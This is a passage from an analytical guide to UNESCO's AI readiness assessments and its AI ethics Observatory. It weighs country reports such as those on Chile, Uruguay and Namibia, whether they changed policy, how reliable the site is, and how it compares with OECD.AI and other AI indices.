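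The two figures UNESCO quoted about Indonesia in 2025 were that it spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development and that it needed nine million more technology workers by 2030. Both are economic figures that an ordinary readiness index could have supplied. Most earlier indices leave out a country's culture and legal framework, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country’s AI Readiness*, an article about the method's introduction in Indonesia. The report's legal and cultural chapters are therefore the best place to look first for what the method adds.

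Cambodia had no final AI strategy, and responsibility for AI was scattered among institutions, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Bangladesh's report is available from both UNESCO and UNDP (UNDP, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025).

India's assessment had the most participants of those for which a number is known. UNESCO and the Indian government consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and elsewhere, and presented the assessment at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. That is about twice as many people as in Chile, though India's population is about 70 times as large. UNESCO reported that S. Krishnan, the senior official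 at India's technology ministry, said at the launch that the government could not shape the field alone.

The reports on El Salvador, Bahrain and the Netherlands were more favourable. El Salvador has laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* calls it a regional leader in AI readiness indicators. UNESCO's method does not rank countries, however, so its assessment does not show that El Salvador is ahead of its neighbours. UNESCO also prepared the report with El Salvador's national AI agency, which had an interest in a good result. Chile's experience shows that having a data protection law is not enough, since Chile had one but no single authority to enforce it.

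The Dutch researchers collected about a hundred indicators and held two workshops with experts in 2024. They praised Dutch legislation and a central public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, according to TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025). TNO describes its position as independent, although two ministries commissioned the work. The list of those consulted includes several universities, three ministries and the employers' federation, but only one organisation that clearly speaks for civil society, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. TNO also suggests some of its own research projects for following up the recommendations. These facts don't make the findings wrong, but outside criticism would help Dutch readers judge them.

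Several problems recur across these countries. Ministries often lack clear rules for sharing data, which UNESCO calls a consistent trend. Rural areas lag behind cities in Chile, Kenya, Senegal and the Maldives, and trained people are scarce almost everywhere. UNESCO picked many of these examples to answer a question about obstacles to science and innovation, so they don't reliably show how common each problem is.

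Most of them are also much older than current AI. A government would have good reason to connect villages, train teachers and pass a data protection law even if chatbots did not exist. The assessments help by showing ministers that AI policy depends on these tasks, but they can also make the newer questions hard to notice in a long list of familiar ones.

### Did the assessments change policy?

An assessment deserves credit for a new measure only if officials had not already planned it and somebody took the idea from the assessment. This will be hard to judge in the Maldives. One of the main recommendations in the country's report was to finish the national AI masterplan for 2025 to 2035, which the government's technology centre was already writing. Publication of the plan would therefore not show that the recommendation had any effect. The proposals for rules against discrimination by AI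 and for sector task forces would be better tests, provided they were not already in the draft plan.

Uruguay shows more clearly how the assessment can influence policy. It had an AI strategy from 2020 and was revising it when the assessment took place. *Mesa de diálogo “Inteligencia Artificial”*, a record by Agesic, the country's digital government agency, shows that the second stage of the revision began on 28 June 2023 with officials from UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF present. Another Agesic document shows that Carolina Aguerre, the consultant who was helping UNESCO apply the method in Uruguay, also took part in the dialogue. She could therefore share findings with the people drafting the strategy before there was a report.

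That probably made the assessment more useful, but it also makes its effect hard to isolate. Agesic's website lists the method among several international references, including the OECD's principles. The agency created its strategic committee on AI and data under article 74 of a national law, and in June 2024 it sent parliament recommendations for regulating AI. The assessment ran alongside this work and may have improved it, but Uruguay would almost certainly have revised its strategy anyway.

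The claim that the assessment influenced policy is stronger for Egypt, but the evidence is weaker. Middle East AI News reports that the assessment's recommendations are part of the second national AI strategy, which covers 2025 to 2030. According to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025), the ministry and UNESCO launched the report in September 2025. By then, most of the strategy's first year had passed. Drafts of the assessment may have reached the people writing the strategy earlier, or the government may intend to use the advice as it carries out the strategy. Outsiders could not compare the two texts before the report was published.

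Cambodia raises a different difficulty because it had more than one adviser. United Nations University (UNU) says it made substantive contributions to the country's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. If the final strategy fixes the division of responsibilities that the assessment criticised, UNESCO and UNU could both reasonably claim some credit.

UNESCO has presented Chile and Uruguay as global examples, according to Indice Latam. Both already had an AI policy, an agency in charge of it and a revision in progress or planned, so someone needed the evidence from an assessment and had the authority to use it. The same assessment may not have much effect in a country with no strategy and no responsible agency, as is the case in many countries that donors want to help.

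Ghana may provide a better test of what an assessment adds, because it began its assessment before completing its national strategy, and the findings are supposed to inform the text. Kazakhstan launched its own assessment in May 2026, with government, business and civil society at the first meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*. Officials in both countries could record their existing plans now, so that anyone who later wants to know what the assessment added has something to compare it with.

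The assessments may also have effects above the national level. UNESCO says it has given the African Union money and guidance for its continental AI strategy, drawing on the 28 African assessments. No single government could have supplied evidence from many countries. But UNESCO does not identify any part of the strategy or its implementation plan that changed as a result, so the size of the contribution is unknown.

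The third McGovern project includes a synthesis of the completed assessments and support for follow-up work. This would be a good opportunity to check each recommendation against later laws and budgets. So far, none of the countries described here offers a clear case of an assessment leading to a new budget or public body.

### The argument over Namibia

Lameck Amugongo, an AI specialist and ethics adviser based in Europe, thinks countries like Namibia have had enough assessments of what they need. In allAfrica's *Why Namibia's Ai Future Won't Be Found in a Report*, he argues that Namibia's readiness report offered little new. An earlier national task force on the "fourth industrial revolution", a common name for AI and related technologies, had already called for many of the same things. A national AI institute, better digital skills, stronger infrastructure and rules on ethics had been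 on the country's agenda for three or four years.

He also objects to the cost. He would use "the millions" spent on such reports to build AI skills in all 121 of Namibia's constituencies, or to provide electricity and computer labs for 70 rural schools over five years. And he thinks the report confuses AI policy with older digital policy such as data protection.

The complaint about repetition is largely persuasive. The reports from Chile and the Maldives also recommended measures that their governments had already begun to prepare. Some of the overlap in Namibia seems to have been deliberate, since the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the Japanese-funded pilot would help countries carry out the recommendations of a summit on the fourth industrial revolution that Namibia had hosted the year before. Repeating old advice can be worthwhile if the new report gives each task to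 a named institution with a date, as Chile's did. But another report would not supply money or staff if the lack of them was why the advice had gone unused for three years.

His argument about money is much weaker. Japan budgeted US$500,000 for its first project, which was planned to reach 12 countries over three years. That is less than US$42,000 per country, or about 750,000 Namibian dollars, before subtracting the cost of developing the tools. Namibia's share of Japan's money was therefore below a million in either currency. Amugongo gives no source for his figure, and he may have meant the cost of all such reports together or the government's own costs. Divided among 14 schools, Namibia's share would have given each a one-time sum of about US$3,000, far too little for electricity and a full computer lab. Namibia also could not have just moved the money to schools, because Japan had approved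 it for a specific UNESCO project.

He is right that skills are urgent. Namibia's report called for better digital skills, and South Africa's found a severe shortage at the basic level. But an assessment can also help a ministry decide where to spend a schools budget, as the finding about the outer islands of the Maldives shows. A government therefore does not have to choose between schools and a cheap assessment, although one with few capable officials has to decide how they spend their time.

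Amugongo supports his case by noting that OpenAI did not carry out a readiness assessment before it built ChatGPT. But a government deciding how hospitals, courts and welfare offices may use a product has a different job from the company building it. AI policy also needs data protection, because many public AI systems use personal records to make decisions about people. He is more convincing when he asks for the proposed AI institute to have a leader with technical and research credentials, since a specialist in data protection law may know little about testing an AI model.

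The best evidence against his general view comes from Chile, where the science minister has said that the new AI policy drew on the assessment. Namibia has no comparable public example yet. Giving the institute a budget and a technically qualified director would be a good answer to his criticism.

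## How to use the site, and how far to rely on it

### Profiles, country reports and state reports

A country profile on the Observatory is a good place to start, but quoting from one without checking is risky. The Global Hub presents profiles alongside global statistics, and a reader can easily mistake both for findings of a readiness assessment. Before using a figure, it is worth checking which year it describes, who collected it and whether the country report contains the same number.

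Chile's country report shows how quickly the information ages. It came out in 2023, but its figure for research spending on natural sciences and engineering was from 2015 and is now eleven years old. Legal findings can go out of date even faster. The assessment team found that no single authority enforced Chile's data protection law, but in December 2024 Chile published a new law that provides for a dedicated agency. A company that relied on the old finding could badly misjudge its legal duties in Chile.

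A blank is also easy to misread, because it may only mean that the team skipped the question. If a country has no published assessment, its profile has no country report to support it.

The country report is the better source. Chile's report has three parts: the answers to the questionnaire, a summary of the concerns people raised in the 2023 consultation, and a roadmap with recommendations. A reader can check the first part against laws and statistics. The second part records what participants thought, and they may have been wrong. The third is advice. None of it is an official UNESCO verdict on Chile, since according to UNESCO's disclaimer in the report, the opinions are the authors' own and "do not commit the Organization".

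Governments also write their own reports, which are easy to confuse with the assessments. All member states have to report to UNESCO every four years on their progress, according to the Österreichische UNESCO-Kommission's *Stellungnahme des Fachbeirats Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), a statement by advisers to Austria's national commission for UNESCO. A state that ignores the Recommendation is still supposed to report on it. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung*, an extract from the minutes of a German parliamentary meeting, Germany had no duty to put the text into national law but had to report on its implementation after four years.

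Germany submitted its first report in February 2025. The federal government and the states agreed on answers to a UNESCO questionnaire. Experts contributed, and the national commission coordinated the work. The answers are public in the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *Erster deutscher Staatenbericht (2025) zur UNESCO-Empfehlung von 2021* (2025). Since Germany does not appear to have published a readiness assessment, this is probably the best UNESCO-related source on the country. But it is a government's description of its own work, prepared without the wider team and consultation that an assessment requires.

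It is unclear how many states answered in this first round, or whether UNESCO publishes all the answers. Another country's report may be available from its national commission for UNESCO. If the four-year schedule holds, the next round is due in about 2029.

### What UNESCO gives up by working with governments

A readiness assessment depends on the government for permission, team members and much of the evidence, whereas an independent monitor chooses which countries to examine, gathers its own evidence and publishes the results even if the government objects. The main danger is probably omission, since a ministry can keep an embarrassing AI system out of a report simply by not mentioning it.

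UNESCO is also in a weak position to overrule a government. MOPAN (2025), an assessment of UNESCO by a network of governments that fund international organisations, found that member states were heavily involved in operational matters and that this made it less clear who was accountable. For instance, the need to satisfy member states delayed a reform of UNESCO's field offices. The assessment was not about AI, but staff who depend this much on member states will find it hard to publish a harsh report over a government's objections.

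UNESCO cites two safeguards for the assessments funded by the McGovern Foundation, open publication of the reports and "global peer review" at the Bangkok forum. Open publication helps because outsiders can look for mistakes. Peer review at a conference is a much weaker check unless the reviewers can see the underlying evidence and publish their criticisms.

In return, UNESCO gets access to ministries. People outside government often can't find out what a ministry is doing. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank the Igarapé Institute, warns that some countries publish much less than others, which can leave gaps in its own database of AI policies and bias the results. An assessment team can ask the ministry directly. Officials who helped to write a recommendation may also be more willing to carry it out.

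This seems a reasonable trade for a government that wants to plan reforms, but a bad one for a journalist who wants to know whether the government keeps its promises. A journalist can still use the country report, especially its descriptions of weaknesses, since officials had little reason to invent them. Claims of success need confirmation from someone outside the process.

### UNESCO's guide to regulating AI

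A country report can show that a government has no law on AI, but a parliament then has to decide what kind of law to write. UNESCO published a consultation paper on this for members of parliament, prepared by Gutiérrez (2024), a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia. The paper drew on discussions at the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, and was open for comments until 19 September 2024. Gutiérrez describes nine approaches to regulating AI, from the lightest to the most coercive.

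| Approach | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | States the values that AI developers and users should follow | Peru's AI law of 2023 |
| Standards | Leaves technical details to standards bodies | The EU AI Act presumes that systems meeting its harmonised standards comply with the matching legal requirements |
| Agile and experimental | Permits supervised trials under more flexible rules | Colombia's data protection agency ran a "sandbox" for AI projects from 2020 to 2022 |
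| Facilitating and enabling | Builds skills, research and infrastructure | A US bill proposed a national computing and data resource for AI researchers |
| Adapting existing laws | Amends laws on crime, data protection and other subjects | A Colombian bill would raise the penalty for impersonating someone with AI |
| Transparency | Requires organisations to disclose information about their systems | French public bodies must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals |
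| Risk | Sets stricter duties for more dangerous uses | Canada has four impact levels for automated decisions by federal bodies |
| Rights | Protects people's rights whatever the level of risk | EU data protection law limits decisions made solely by automated means |
| Liability | Assigns responsibility and penalties | The EU AI Act has fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited uses |

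The nine are parts of laws more than types of law, and Gutiérrez stresses that most countries combine them. He uses the EU AI Act to illustrate five of them and Brazil's AI bill to illustrate six, so a parliament doesn't have to choose just one row of the table.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, argued that the EU should have based its law on rights rather than risk, because human rights are not negotiable and a company must respect them even when the risk seems low. The practical argument for a risk-based law is that a regulator with few staff can concentrate on the systems most likely to cause serious harm. A law can combine the two approaches by giving everyone a few basic rights and adding duties for dangerous systems.

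The category of facilitating measures is less convincing. Gutiérrez defines regulation as binding rules, but one of his examples in this category is the RAM, which is not binding. A government should not count a completed assessment as AI regulation.

His advice on what to do before drafting is more useful. He suggests that legislators first identify the problem they want to solve, then ask whether something other than a new law would solve it better, and only then consider whether regulation is feasible. He also warns against copying foreign rules without the institutions that make them work. Many countries in the Observatory need this warning, since their assessments found no agency able to enforce a complicated AI law.

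The paper is a draft and contains some errors. For example, it numbers Brazil's bill 2238 instead of 2338 and swaps the numbers of two UN resolutions on AI. Many of its examples were bills that might never pass. UNESCO has since issued *Governing AI*, a 23-page brief with the same nine approaches, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation*. Readers should use the newer version and still check the current law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026 and that the EU has revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems.

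### Which source to use for which question

According to ITU, the Observatory is meant to serve policymakers, regulators, academics, companies and civil society. It is not designed to follow bills through parliament, so some of their questions are easier to answer elsewhere. Gutiérrez's paper for UNESCO has a sensible list of eight websites for following AI regulation. The list leaves out the Observatory, which was about six months old at the time, perhaps because he adapted the list from one published in February 2024.

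OECD.AI, which is on the list, does this job better. Its policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points can add entries, and OECD analysts update them. The OECD page on Chile includes projects that began in 2025, after the 2023 country report, such as free training in generative AI for public employees and small businesses.

Its entries also need careful reading. A recent date on an entry does not mean that the policy is recent. According to OECD (2026), a national contact point added the entry on UNESCO's Recommendation on 11 May 2026, four and a half years after states adopted the text, and an analyst updated it six days later. The entry on a Chilean permit service with two AI assistants describes it as reducing processing times. Readers should treat this as the project's aim until there are before-and-after figures.

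Two other sources give countries scores. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), now in its eighth edition, which ranks governments by how well they could use AI for the public's benefit. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by the Global Center on AI Governance, is closer to UNESCO's subject. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, its 2026 edition has 68,138 data points on 38 indicators and includes evidence on implementation and civil society participation.

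| | Observatory | OECD.AI | Oxford Insights index | Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 13 countries with a published or launched report | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | 195 governments | 135 countries and jurisdictions |
| Updating | When a country finishes an assessment | Entry by entry | By edition | By edition; 2024 and 2026 so far |
| Method | Questionnaire, consultation and recommendations | Descriptions of policies | Scores and a ranking | Scores based on 38 indicators |
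| Comparing countries | Difficult, because teams use different sources | Possible for policies, but some may be missing | Easy, within the index's definition of readiness | Easy, within the index's definition of responsible AI |
| Who supplies the information | National teams that include officials | National contact points and OECD analysts | Oxford Insights | The index's researchers |

Someone who wants to know what AI policies a country has should start with OECD.AI and then read the official texts. The country report is better for finding out why a policy isn't working, or which ministry would have to fix it. For comparing many countries, the Oxford Insights index suits questions about governments' capacity to use AI, and the Global Index suits questions about protecting people. A high rank in the Oxford Insights index is not evidence of strong protection, because part of the score comes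 from the technology sector and data infrastructure.

Comparing scores can be misleading. Different indexes often disagree about the same country, partly because they measure different things. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies the Oxford Insights index as measuring demand for AI and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool as measuring supply. A country that uses a lot of AI but develops little could do well on the first and badly on the second. Anyone who quotes a ranking should therefore say what it measures.

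These sources are also not fully independent of one another. OECD.AI has an entry on Cambodia's readiness report, and Chile's assessment team took one of its two counts of AI papers from the OECD. If the Observatory and OECD.AI give the same figure, one may have copied it from the other. Oxford Insights says UNESCO uses its *Government AI Readiness Index* as a key benchmark, although UNESCO declines to rank countries. The firm was promoting the index when it said this, and did not explain how UNESCO uses it.

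### Other UN work on AI

The closest overlap is with UNDP, which had completed 26 AI Landscape Assessments by 2026. The two UN agencies could therefore ask the same few officials for much of the same information. Bangladesh is a better model, since UNDP and UNESCO both distribute its readiness report. A government offered both studies should ask the agencies to share one team and one set of data, or to explain what the second study would add.

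Two newer UN bodies do not replace the Observatory, because neither studies countries one by one. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. At the same time, it set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others to discuss what to do.

They could help each other, though. A national team could use the panel's findings to write the questions on generative AI and severe risks that the readiness questionnaire lacks. The country reports could give the Dialogue evidence from governments that lack the staff to prepare detailed submissions. The clearest link so far is that UNESCO released *Governing AI* shortly before the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, so that legislators could use it there.

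### What outside reviewers have concluded

UNESCO as a whole has had the most scrutiny. MOPAN praised its "considerable foresight" in starting work on AI ethics before 2019, and noted that the Recommendation came with diagnostic tools, reporting mechanisms and platforms for exchanging knowledge. This strongly supports UNESCO's decision to write a standard early, but it is much weaker support for the tools, because MOPAN did not show that they had worked. Its review also covered the years up to 2024, before most of the country reports came out.

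But MOPAN also said that UNESCO still needed indicators of outcomes, meaning the changes its work brings about, and this criticism matters more to the Observatory than the praise. Without such indicators, UNESCO can count the assessments it has finished, but it will struggle to show that any of them led to a better law. MOPAN also found that donors earmark all of their voluntary contributions and tie 59% of the money to specific projects. This funding suits a national assessment, which has a clear end, better than a website that needs regular updates.

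The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which oversees the whole UN system, published its own review in March 2026. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2025) found that UNESCO had improved its evaluations but did not yet systematically use the findings in planning. UNESCO could therefore keep asking a question even after its synthesis of the completed assessments shows that the question is useless. The review also found many vacancies in field operations, so a government planning an assessment should ask early who in the local UNESCO office will work on it.

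Goitsemang also reported that UNESCO has no method for measuring the impact of partnerships that don't involve money. The Observatory relies on several of these, including its networks of experts and civil society groups. The review recommended that UNESCO concentrate on areas where it clearly leads in setting standards and has an advantage over other organisations. AI ethics probably qualifies, but the case for UNESCO's country assessments is less obvious because UNDP does similar work.

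Scholars have written more about the RAM than about the website. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as a tool for national diagnosis and policy discussion, and value its breadth because good governance depends on more than formal policy. Their own method scores the text of official policies in seven countries and the EU. They conclude that the two methods suit different questions, which is fair, because a policy can set out a detailed duty that no agency has the staff to enforce. They explain the RAM's purpose but do not test whether its findings are accurate.

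The 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI went further and called UNESCO's work "the main mechanism for building country-level capacity in responsible AI". This outside judgement carries some weight, but the same edition reported that most countries scored highly on international cooperation, citing their adoption of the Recommendation. All of UNESCO's members at the time adopted it, so adoption is weak evidence of what any one of them has done since.

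Gutiérrez wrote that the Recommendation had influenced AI bills in several countries, including one in Colombia. The principles he quotes from that bill include "inclusive growth", "sustainable development and wellbeing" and "human-centered values and equity". These phrases are almost identical to ones in the OECD's 2019 AI principles. UNESCO may also have influenced the bill, but this wording is better evidence of the OECD's influence.

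There appears to be no independent study of the Observatory's accuracy or use. A researcher with few resources could begin one by comparing a sample of profiles with the country reports and current law, and asking officials in those countries whether they have ever used the site to make a decision.
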